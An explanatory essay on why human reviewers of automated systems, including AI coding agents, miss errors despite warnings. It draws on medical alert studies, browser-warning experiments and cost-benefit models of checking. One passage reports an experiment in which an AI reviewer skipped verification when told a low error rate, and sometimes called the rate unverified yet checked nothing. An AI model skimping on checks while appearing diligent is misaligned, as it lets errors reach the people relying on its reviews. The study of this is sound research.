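# Why Drawing Reviewers' Attention to Errors Often Fails to Make Them Check

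## What a reviewer is asked to do, and how failure is measured

Many automated systems work under a human reviewer, who can accept, change or stop what the system proposes or does. A doctor confirms a drug order that software has partly filled in, a pilot watches an autopilot, and a programmer approves code that an AI agent wrote. This arrangement depends on the reviewer catching the system's errors. Reviewers often let errors through, including some that an on-screen warning correctly flagged. Designers tend to respond with a brighter warning, a reminder or another confirmation box. Whether that helps depends on why the reviewer let the error through.

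*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a 33-year-old man with epilepsy who was due to go home from hospital on 500 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, once a day. The ordering software filled in "three times daily" by default, and the resident (a doctor in training), who did not know the system well, left this unchanged, although the resident's discharge note gave the correct frequency. The software then raised an alert about the high dose, and the resident overrode it. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert too, and the community pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. The man took three times the intended dose for two days, until his mother noticed that he had difficulty walking. The harm was temporary.

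It is hard to say what went wrong when the resident overrode the alert. The resident may have closed the box without taking in the words, read it and assumed it was another false alarm, or read it and gone back to the order but still not seen the wrong frequency. The outcome is the same in each case, but a better-designed box would help with only some of them.

### The four steps of a check

To succeed, a reviewer has to notice the signal, decide to check, find the error and act on it. Checking here means comparing the output with other evidence before accepting it. For the resident, that meant opening the discharge note rather than rereading the order, which contained the mistake.

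People can get this wrong in good faith. In 2013 a San Francisco hospital gave a sixteen-year-old about 38 times the intended dose of the antibiotic Septra. According to EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, the dose field had defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The nurse who was to hand over the 39 pills thought it seemed a lot. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the nurse considered asking the head nurse, decided not to because the head nurse was busy, and scanned the barcode on the first pill. The scanner confirmed 39 pills because it checked against the same wrong order. A louder warning would have added little, because the nurse already suspected a problem.

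The usual interventions work on different steps:

| Step | Example of failure | Interventions aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the signal | A doctor closes the alert without taking in the text | Warning design: size, colour, position, wording |
| Deciding to look | A doctor reads the alert and assumes it is false, or has no time | Payment, accountability, staffing, fewer false alerts |
| Finding the error | A pharmacist opens the record and compares the wrong thing | Training, better evidence on the screen, staffing |
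| Acting on it | A nurse doubts the dose and gives it anyway | Hard stops, authority to refuse |

Staffing appears twice because spare time makes people more willing to look and also lets them look properly. A hard stop is an alert that blocks the action until the user does something other than dismiss it. Unlike the other entries, it can prevent harm even when the reviewer has understood nothing, but it can also block a correct order.

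Baysari lists six remedies for ignored alerts. Two change how the alert looks, and four change which alerts appear and who sees them. None addresses pay, staffing or the consequences for the person who dismisses an alert.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which failures can be counted step by step. Its 36 participants completed short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the built-in tests despite a planted defect, and the instructions explained that those tests covered only basic functionality. In a billing task, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

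The experiment produced 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 and failed to fix it in the other 43. In 6 of those 43, the participant did nothing beyond running the mandatory tests. In 23, the participant also made a general check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 5, the participant tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, the participant's own test or inspection exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it. In the last 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

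The decision whether to look accounts for 29 of the 43 misses if the group of 23 all count as people who never really looked, but only 6 if they count as people who looked badly. Asking an agent whether its own code is right adds no independent evidence, so it is not checking under the strict definition, while rerunning an example is a weak form of checking. Nothing on the screen flagged these defects, so the experiment did not test whether people notice warnings. The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and knew that researchers were recording them, which probably made them more willing to look than a doctor at the end of a shift.

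### Terms that are easy to run together

Salience is how strongly a signal stands out because of its size, colour, position or movement, or because it interrupts someone's work. A red box that covers the order form is more salient than a grey line beneath it. Habituation is responding less and less to a signal that repeats without consequence, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. Habituation can happen without the person judging whether the signal deserves attention.

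Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts among people who receive many of them, as when a pharmacist reads the first ten warnings of a shift but dismisses the fiftieth without reading it. The pharmacist may have habituated to the warnings, or worked out that they are usually wrong, rather than become tired as the name suggests. Habituation and learned distrust call for different help. A systematic review by Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) defines alert fatigue as dismissals "due to excessive or irrelevant alerts". This definition includes a cause, so nobody can count alert fatigue without first knowing why people dismissed the alerts.

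Automation bias is using an automated cue in place of one's own search for evidence. It can cause omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist passes a dangerous dose after no alert appears. It can also cause commission errors, where a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when a doctor halves a correct dose on the software's recommendation. The phenytoin case is harder to classify because the resident accepted a wrong default from the software, which looks like a commission error, and then rejected a correct alert from the same software.

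### What the measures can show

The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without following them. Ordering software can log every dismissal, so the rate is simple to collect, but it is easy to misread because a dismissed alert may have been wrong.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, most of which assessed whether overrides were justified. The share of overrides that expert raters judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. A high override rate therefore does not prove neglect, and for some kinds of alert it mostly means that the alerts were bad.

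Ratings of whether a decision was "appropriate" also don't show whether the prescriber read the alert. Pharmacists and doctors reviewed patients' charts and compared the prescriber's stated reason with guidelines, and they agreed closely with one another. But they were rating the decision, and a doctor who dismisses every allergy alert unread will usually be right if most of those alerts are wrong. One of the most common reasons prescribers gave was "will monitor", which may describe a plan or may just be the quickest way to close the box. Only 5 of the 23 studies looked at whether patients were harmed. Baysari's own research also found that the doctors who received the alerts were often not the ones who had chosen the drug.

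Doctors with the same override rate can stop very different numbers of errors. Suppose 10 out of 100 alerts point to real errors. A doctor who investigates every alert and dismisses only the 90 false ones has an override rate of 90% and stops all 10 errors. A doctor who dismisses 90 alerts at random has the same override rate but stops only one error on average.

The catch rate separates them. It is the share of real errors that a reviewer stops. Calculating it requires knowing how many errors there were. In ordinary work nobody knows, because missed errors go unnoticed until they cause harm, so researchers plant errors. In the coding experiment the catch rate was 28 out of 71, or 39%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching agent actions that reached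 them as permission prompts, so the catch rate at the prompt was about 60%.

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on which defects are planted. Dissanayake and colleagues report catch rates from 8% to 75% for individual coding tasks, so the same participants would have looked careless or excellent depending on which defects were chosen. A reviewer can also reach a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, so studies should also count wrongly blocked actions.

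Approval rates have the same weakness as override rates. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* cautions that repeated approval by software practitioners working with AI agents may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Time per case is easy to record, and very short times are informative, because nobody compares a prescription with a patient's chart in one second. Long times are less informative. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but anyone who found a defect then had to repair it, so some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair. The amount of activity is an even worse measure, because it can stay the same while checking improves. After participants had seen their results, their catch rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, while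 the share of tasks in which they did some extra evaluation stayed at about 92%.

Asking reviewers how sure they are does not reliably show whether they missed an error. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses.

### Where the worry comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, concerns process plants, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over if they fail. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks the designers could not automate. One of those tasks is watching for the automation's failures.

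Bainbridge's objections to this job apply to all four steps. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. The operator therefore needs an alarm, and someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators will also not watch a display if the controls are very unlikely to fail, which sounds more like a decision than a lapse. Errors are hard to find because the computer considers too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator who does find a fault may also act on it badly, because manual skills fade without use.

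Bainbridge accepted that rare events need alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but thought that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator. She also thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep people awake, since they would stop trusting it. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

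In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, and automation bias, two subjects that had mostly been treated separately. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

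The finding about competing tasks suggests that reviewers can miss errors because of an earlier choice about where to look. An operator who turns from a reliable autopilot to a demanding manual job will miss a fault on the autopilot's display, but the decision to turn away may have been sensible. The evidence is sometimes taken to mean only that reviewers fail because they do not notice errors, which leaves out this earlier choice.

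### Not noticing, or not checking

There are two rival explanations. One is that reviewers never properly notice the signal, but would check if they did. The other is that they notice it but don't check, because checking takes effort and seldom seems worthwhile.

People who retell the Septra overdose tend to draw on both. MedCity News, writing about Robert Wachter's book on the case, *The Digital Doctor*, repeats the description of the alert as "a model of bad design", which points to a failure to notice. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, from a US government patient-safety site, attributes the overdose in large part to colleagues who had told the ordering doctor to ignore the alerts, which is closer to a policy than an oversight. The twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment split in a similar way. One knew when it was happening and called it "more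 of a discipline problem" than an awareness problem. Another said that when really busy they might not even realise they were doing it.

The obvious test is to change one thing at a time. If reviewers fail to notice warnings, a more salient warning should raise the catch rate even when nothing else about the job changes. If they notice warnings but do not check, salience should have little effect, and the catch rate should change with pay, time, accountability or the share of alerts that are real. But each of these changes can affect both noticing and checking. A bonus may lead a reviewer to scan the screen more carefully, and a red box may persuade a doctor that a particular alert is worth checking.

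A cleaner test measures noticing and checking separately. Researchers can ask reviewers right after a case what the warning said, and use the software's log to see whether they opened the evidence that would have settled the matter. If reviewers can repeat the warning but never opened the evidence, they noticed the warning but did not check. If most reviewers who miss errors cannot say what the warning was about, and nearly all who can say went on to look at the evidence, the problem is noticing.

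Even this test can mislead when the habit is old. In the first week, a resident may choose to follow a colleague's advice to ignore the alerts. A year later, the same resident may close the alert box by reflex and recall none of its text, which the test would record as a failure to notice. To find out whether the original choice still matters, an experimenter would have to change the incentive to check and keep the change in place long enough for the reflex to wear off.

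## Why a reviewer may decide not to check

Checking takes effort, and most checks find nothing wrong. A reviewer who weighs the effort against the benefit gains from checking when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss the reviewer personally bears if the error gets through, and c is the burden of the check on the reviewer. The left-hand side is the average loss a check prevents. L can include blame, rework or a bad conscience as well as money, and c includes tedium and the delay to other work.

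For example, a clerk might approve insurance payments that software has prepared. One payment in a hundred is wrong, a check finds 80% of the wrong ones, and the clerk values the time and trouble of a check at $1. The clerk has to make 125 checks, on average, to stop one error, so checking is worthwhile only if a missed error costs the clerk more than $125. If a missed error costs the clerk $50, each check saves the clerk only 40 cents on average. The insurer loses $5,000 on each wrong payment, so the same check saves the insurer an average of $40. The clerk can know these numbers, notice everything on the screen and still approve payments without reading them. If the software improves until only one payment in a thousand is wrong, the clerk's threshold rises from $125 to $1,250, so a reward for catching errors has to grow as errors become rarer.

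### When a louder warning should help

Suppose the insurer puts a banner reading "Please check carefully" on every payment. The banner appears on right and wrong payments alike, so it does not change p for any of them, and it does not affect d, L or c. Making it red and twice the size would not change these values either, so a clerk who reads every word still has the same reason to skip the check.

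An alert that is more likely to appear on a wrong payment than on a correct one raises p for the payment in front of the clerk. A clerk who would personally lose $50 from a missed error should check whenever p is above 2.5%. Suppose the alert appears on 90 of the 100 wrong payments in every 10,000. If it also appears on 5% of the correct payments, there are 495 false alerts, about 15% of alerts are real, and a check is worth about $6 to the clerk. If it appears on 40% of the correct payments, there are 3,960 false alerts and only 2.2% of alerts are real, which is below the 2.5% threshold. A check is then worth 89 cents, and the clerk does better to dismiss the alert.

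Salience affects whether the clerk notices the alert. Suppose the clerk overlooks half of the alerts because they appear in grey below the form. Moving the accurate alert to the middle of the screen would bring another 45 wrong payments to the clerk's attention, and the clerk would stop about 36 of them. Moving the inaccurate alert would not stop any more wrong payments, because the clerk would dismiss the extra alerts. Greater salience should therefore help only when people miss an alert they would act on if they saw it.

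A warning can also change d or c, for instance by pointing to the suspicious field, which makes the check quicker and more likely to succeed. People act on what they believe p to be, so a new and alarming box may raise that belief until experience lowers it, even if the box carries no information.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

The argument that ignoring warnings can be reasonable comes from computer security. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users were rejecting security advice because following it was more trouble than it was worth. Experts had mostly explained careless users as lazy or as struggling with badly designed tools. Advice is worth following only if the burden of following it is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. Δp corresponds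 to p × d in the clerk's case, and H corresponds to L.

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, advice that prevents it entirely should take each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day. Herley put American losses from phishing (fake websites that steal passwords) at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, which is about 2.6 minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Learning to spot a fake web address takes longer than that. Users also bore little of the loss, because banks generally refunded victims and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the theft within two days, even if the customer had been careless.

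The certificate warnings Herley describes are the closest parallel to a reviewer's alert. Browsers show these warnings when a website's proof of identity is out of date or does not match its address. In 2009 phishing sites rarely used certificates, so the warnings came almost entirely from legitimate sites with clerical errors. Herley found no evidence that a warning had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all were false positives. If that is right, p was close to zero, and a brighter warning would have given users no better reason to stop.

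The 2.6-minute figure leaves out the time victims spend clearing up. Herley put the yearly share of phishing victims at 0.37%, so counting ten hours of cleanup per victim would raise the limit by about two minutes. Even the higher limit wouldn't justify much advice.

A more serious weakness is that Herley infers from people's behaviour whether the effort is worthwhile to them. Herley writes that if users' behaviour "forms the scales", they have decided the effort is too great. But if whatever people do shows what their effort is worth to them, no behaviour could count against the theory.

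Herley's conclusion is also stronger than the one about the clerk. Herley claims that much security advice burdens users as a whole more than the attacks it addresses, so everyone would be better off without it. In the insurance example, the check is well worth making, and only the clerk who has to make it would rather not.

### Making a check cheaper

A fair test needs someone other than the reviewer to set how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) did this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations had taken nearly as much effort as doing the task, in which case the explanations would have left c almost unchanged.

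Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the path. The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

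The highlighted path made no difference in small mazes, since people could solve those easily without it. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either, although the researchers had expected it to. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because participants had to trace it through the maze word by word.

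Another study, with 114 people, varied the benefit of checking by paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents. The highlighted path had a larger estimated effect than the bonus, which suggests that making answers easier to check can reduce these mistakes more than raising a small reward fiftyfold.

One version of the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The colour made the error more salient, but it also raised p to near certainty and reduced the check to a glance. The sample was small. The simulation could also colour the error only because it already had the error's location, and a real system with that information could correct its answer instead.

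The maze studies also show that L has to include more than money. Those 15 people earned $4 whether they were right or wrong, so their pay gave them no reason to check. Wanting to do the task properly, or fearing that the researchers would reject careless work, was evidently enough to make them check when checking took a second, but it may not be enough when checking takes ten minutes.

### How long to check, and for whose benefit

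In the inequality a reviewer either checks or does not. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long a reviewer should spend. The model assumes that finding an error takes κ minutes on average if there is one to find, and that each further minute of looking is less likely to turn it up than the last. A reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of trouble later. With p and L as before (L now in minutes) and R for the minutes needed to repair an error once found, the best checking time is

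t = κ × ln(p / p\*), where p\* = κ / (L − R)

If p is below p\*, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through counts as a loss of 600 minutes, so p\* is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, less than a minute if 1% do, and no time if 0.5% do.

As long as p is above p\*, the reviewer lets through the same share of bad drafts, 0.85%, regardless of the software's quality. When the software improves, the reviewer checks less, by just enough to cancel the improvement. The work gets faster but no more accurate until the software is so good that the reviewer stops checking altogether.

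Lijo's reviewer counts all 600 minutes, even though other people may bear most of them. A reviewer who counts only 60 of them has a threshold of 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. That reviewer would not open a draft from software that got one case in twelve wrong.

Misjudging p has a similar effect. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the software is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes on each draft, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. Once the later effects of the extra errors are counted, the total loss is 33.5 minutes. Anyone who measures only the reviewer's speed will mistake over-trust for an improvement. The exact formula depends on how search times vary, and it failed when Lijo tried other patterns, but in all twelve of those comparisons over-trust still made the reviewer no slower and no more accurate.

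Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave an error rate of 2%, about three-quarters of reviews made no lookups. At 10% and above, every review looked up all nine figures. The formula predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate, but 96% of reviews made either no lookups or all nine.

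When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews made no lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, none went out with one. Lijo also tried reminding the model to treat the stated rate as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The reminder gave the model no better estimate of p, so under the inequality it should have little effect. These results are weak evidence about people because the model was doing arithmetic with prices that its instructions supplied.

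*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) examines how a reviewer's interests differ from an employer's. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI without checking the result, or pass it to an AI and check. The employer gains more than the worker from a correct result, loses more from a wrong one, and bears only part of the worker's effort.

In the paper's illustrative example, a worker gains by delegating to an AI without checking its output, while the institution loses. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI gets 65% right. Doing the task by hand takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, and the worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors. Working by hand is worth 2.0 units to the worker, and delegating without checking is worth 3.1. For the institution, the same switch cuts the value of the work from 6.75 units to 4.9. The worker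 has not misjudged the AI, and the result does not depend on attention.

A small change, such as a slight improvement in the AI, can lead a worker who is bad at checking to switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything unchecked, and the institution can end up worse off with the better AI. Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real records, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's advice, and took about a third less time with the advice. This appears to match the model's prediction, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a test.

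### Habit or calculation

Nobody multiplies probabilities before closing a dialog box. If long practice has turned closing the box into a reflex, the models above describe a choice that never takes place. The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| Change | If people calculate | If people act from habit |
|---|---|---|
| A missed error costs the reviewer more | More checking at once | Little change until the habit breaks |
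| Checking becomes quicker | More checking | Little change |
| The same warning gets a new look | Little change | More attention until the new look is familiar |
| An important box resembles a trivial one | People respond to what it says | People click through it |
| A warning appears more often but is right as often | Little change | Less and less attention |

The best evidence for habit concerns boxes that look alike. In the field experiment *Trained to accept?*, 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a request for consent. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily they accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary reduced acceptance. People seem to have carried over a response from licence agreements, which they usually have to accept to continue. A user who weighed the effort of reading against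 its benefit might do something similar, since reading such boxes has rarely been useful. But that user would be judging the whole category in advance, which is hard to distinguish from habit.

Habit explains the results of other studies less well. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people when they met a real browser warning. Their reasons for heeding or ignoring it varied with the situation, and habituation did not stand out as the main problem. However, asking people for a reason may prompt them to invent one, and people who stop to answer a survey are probably not the ones who click by reflex.

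Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, offered online workers money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. Of those who viewed the offer, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% ran it for a dollar. For half of the downloads, Windows was set to ask whether to give the program full control of the computer, but this warning made no detectable difference.

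The effect of the payment suggests that users were calculating, although the dollar offer also attracted many more viewers, who may have differed from the others. Users may have dismissed the failed warning by reflex, or they may have discounted it because they knew that Windows shows the same box for many harmless programs. Some never saw it, because they had an older version of Windows or had perhaps turned the feature off.

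In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested the effects of effort and appearance by altering the cookie banners people saw while browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8% on websites the researchers chose and by 9.4% in people's own browsing. Greying out every option except "accept all" raised acceptance by less than 2%. An extra click therefore mattered much more than colour. This does not rule out habit, because people who press whichever button is nearest would also reject less often when the "reject all" button was hidden. Showing banners up to every ten minutes rather than every hour had no significant effect, which counts against simple habituation, although a week of extra banners may add little to years of seeing them. The study also concerned privacy choices, which had no wrong answer, rather than checking for errors.

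*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring both influences in the same people. The researchers gave online workers a simulated bank account containing up to $5 of real money and told them that a "hacker" had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of emptying it. Participants could reduce the risk by agreeing to enter a code from a text message at each login. Roughly half of the choices left participants best off, counting the dollar value the researchers put on participants' time, and people chose better when the risk was higher. Among those facing a medium risk, 58% chose well in the first round and 69% in the second.

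People's earlier choices explained about 35% of the variation in their later ones. Knowing how long the codes took explained about 15%, and the stated risk and whether people were protecting money they already had explained between 9% and 15%. This seems to favour habit, although people may also repeat a choice deliberately, for example by refusing text messages each time because they find them a nuisance.

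People respond to incentives, but the clearest results come from tasks that were new to them. The maze participants changed their behaviour within a single session when the bonus changed, and they had no routine to unlearn. A clerk who has spent a year dismissing alerts, of which 2% were real, has a routine to unlearn. If the insurer improves the alerts until 15% are real, checking them becomes worthwhile that same day, but the clerk habitually dismisses them unread and can learn of the improvement only by opening some.

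## Making warnings harder to miss

Making a warning more salient can mean any of three changes. Designers can make the warning easier to see, through size, colour, pictures or movement. They can stop the task until the user responds. They can also make the cautious choice the easiest one, for instance by giving it the only prominent button.

These changes should help different people. A more visible warning helps people who would act on it if they noticed it. An interruption makes people notice a warning, though they may still not read it. A safer default can protect people who read nothing. Many redesigns combine all three changes, so the most useful experiments test each one separately.

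Most of these experiments come from computer security, because browsers show millions of warnings and can record what users do next. Most participants were trying to visit a website when they saw a warning, so they were more like a doctor who sees an alert while ordering a drug than a clerk whose whole job is to find errors.

### Interrupting the task

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) told 60 people they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. The researchers then sent them fake emails that threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The link led to an imitation login page, where most participants saw a phishing warning. The Firefox warning and one version of the Internet Explorer warning interrupted the task and made the user choose whether to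 continue. The other Internet Explorer version was a passive pop-up with no recommendation and no option except to close it.

| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than having no warning. This was partly because it was easy to miss. The pop-up could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing closed it by accident. But seven of the nine people who gave away their details with this warning in place had seen it at least once, and some of the people who read it did not know what they were supposed to do.

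Both interrupting warnings stopped the task, so interruption cannot explain why Firefox's worked so much better. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference. Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning recognised it, compared with 4 of the 20 Firefox users. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate errors, which people had learned to click past. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." But participants used the browser they already had, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

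People did not have to read a warning to benefit from it. Only 13 of the 20 Firefox users read theirs in full, but all 20 left the fake sites. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning unread, went back to the email and clicked the link again. After doing this four or five times, they gave up because they thought the websites were broken. The default protected them even though they never noticed the danger.

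The effect of interruptions also varies widely in everyday use. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million full-page warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users overrode 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome, 9.1% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome, and 33.0% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

Chrome users overrode certificate warnings about four times as often as phishing warnings, although both blocked the page. Phishing and malware warnings were almost always right, while many certificate warnings were false alarms, as Herley had complained. This fits the idea that people respond to how often a warning is right, but the warnings also differed in wording and appeared on different kinds of site.

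Users overrode between 11.2% and 24.9% of Chrome's malware warnings, depending on the week, even though the warning's design stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt attribute the variation to changes in the list of dangerous sites. If a well-known website accidentally loaded an advertisement from a listed address, Chrome blocked the whole page, and users who trusted the website may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed no warning, and its override rate stayed within one percentage point of its monthly average.

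Users also showed signs of habituation. The most common certificate error, an issuer that the browser did not recognise, caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users overrode it 81.8% of the time. They overrode the less common warnings about expired certificates 57.4% of the time, and took longer to decide. Repetition may have dulled their response to the common error. But regular users of a site with an unrecognised issuer see the warning on every visit and expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises them.

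### Which part of a redesign works

The gap between the two browsers led researchers at Google to test changes to Chrome's certificate warning. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reported what users did after 130,754 warnings in seven randomly assigned versions. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) tested a fuller redesign on almost 18,000 warnings. Every version interrupted the user, so interruption cannot account for the differences in their results.

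| Change to Chrome's warning | Heeded before | Heeded after |
|---|---|---|
| Added a picture of a policeman | 32.1% | 31.1% |
| Added a picture of a criminal | 32.1% | 33.5% |
| Added a red traffic light | 32.1% | 31.2% |
| Copied Firefox's whole warning page | 32.1% | 43.9% |
| Simpler text only | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Simpler text and a safer default, grey background | 30.9% | 58.3% |
| Simpler text and a safer default, yellow background | 30.9% | 53.3% |

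Most of the improvement came from the safer default. The new design gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". With the text held constant, this raised the share of warnings users heeded by 26 percentage points. The pictures made almost no difference, and the yellow background, which the researchers had expected to help, did worse than the grey one.

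Why the default worked is less clear. Hiding the link adds a click, but the 2014 experiment suggests that one more click rarely stops someone who has decided to continue. In the versions copied from Firefox, 98% of the people who took the first step towards the website also took the second, though that figure excludes anyone who was put off before the first step. People may have taken the blue button as a recommendation, or may not have realised that they could continue. Similarly, in the cookie-banner experiment, hiding a choice mattered much more than greying it out.

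The redesign did not depend on people understanding the threat. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses about the text of various browsers' warnings. One question tested whether people knew which data was at risk if someone ignored the error while checking email. They could answer that the computer might get malware or, correctly, that a hacker might read the email. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% of people chose the correct answer, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is about what guessing would produce.

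The effect lasted after Google released the design to everyone. Users heeded 37% of certificate warnings in the last month of the old version, 62% just after the change, and 61% several months later. But most users saw no more than one of these warnings a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new page. A pharmacist who sees fifty alerts a shift would get used to a new alert design much sooner.

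People can also heed more warnings without avoiding more attacks. The researchers could not tell which warnings were real, and some of the extra people who turned back must have been avoiding harmless websites. That may be a minor inconvenience for a browser user, but in a hospital, a default that holds back correct drug orders along with wrong ones could do serious harm.

### Making people handle the text

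Researchers have to show people both good and bad requests to find out whether a design helps them tell the two apart. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues did this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) with 2,277 online workers they had hired to review games. One of the game websites showed what looked like a request from Windows to install software. Some participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

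With an ordinary box, 63% of people installed the genuine software and 61% installed the suspicious software, so the misspelt publisher's name made almost no difference. When the researchers put the publisher's name in yellow on black, the share who installed the suspicious software fell to 39%, while 65% installed the genuine software. When people had to retype the name before they could install, 32% installed the suspicious software and 60% the genuine software.

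Greater visibility worked here, although it had failed in Chrome. It probably worked because the highlighting drew attention to the only text that distinguished a safe request from a dangerous one. A yellow background or a picture of a policeman doesn't help the user tell the two apart.

A second experiment tested a delay. A game asked for access to the user's computer, and with an ordinary box, 57% of people granted a harmless request and 51% granted a dangerous one. When an animation and a ten-second wait came before they could agree, the figures fell to 24% and 19%. The delay reduced both by about the same amount, so it prevented harm without helping people tell the dangerous request from the harmless one. The groups were small, with about 35 people seeing each version of the delayed request.

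The third experiment tested what happens after many repetitions. Participants had five minutes to answer as many identical boxes as they could, and at first the only answer was "Yes". After about two and a half minutes, or 22 boxes in some groups, a line of text showing the box count changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." Participants received the same pay if they finished early, so almost anyone who read the line had a good reason to follow it.

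Only 14% of people with the plain box did so the first time the new text appeared. With the line highlighted in yellow, 15% did, so highlighting lost the advantage it had shown in the first experiment. Other designs blocked the "Yes" button until an animation finished, or until the user moved the mouse across the text or retyped it. With these designs, between 43% and 73% did so.

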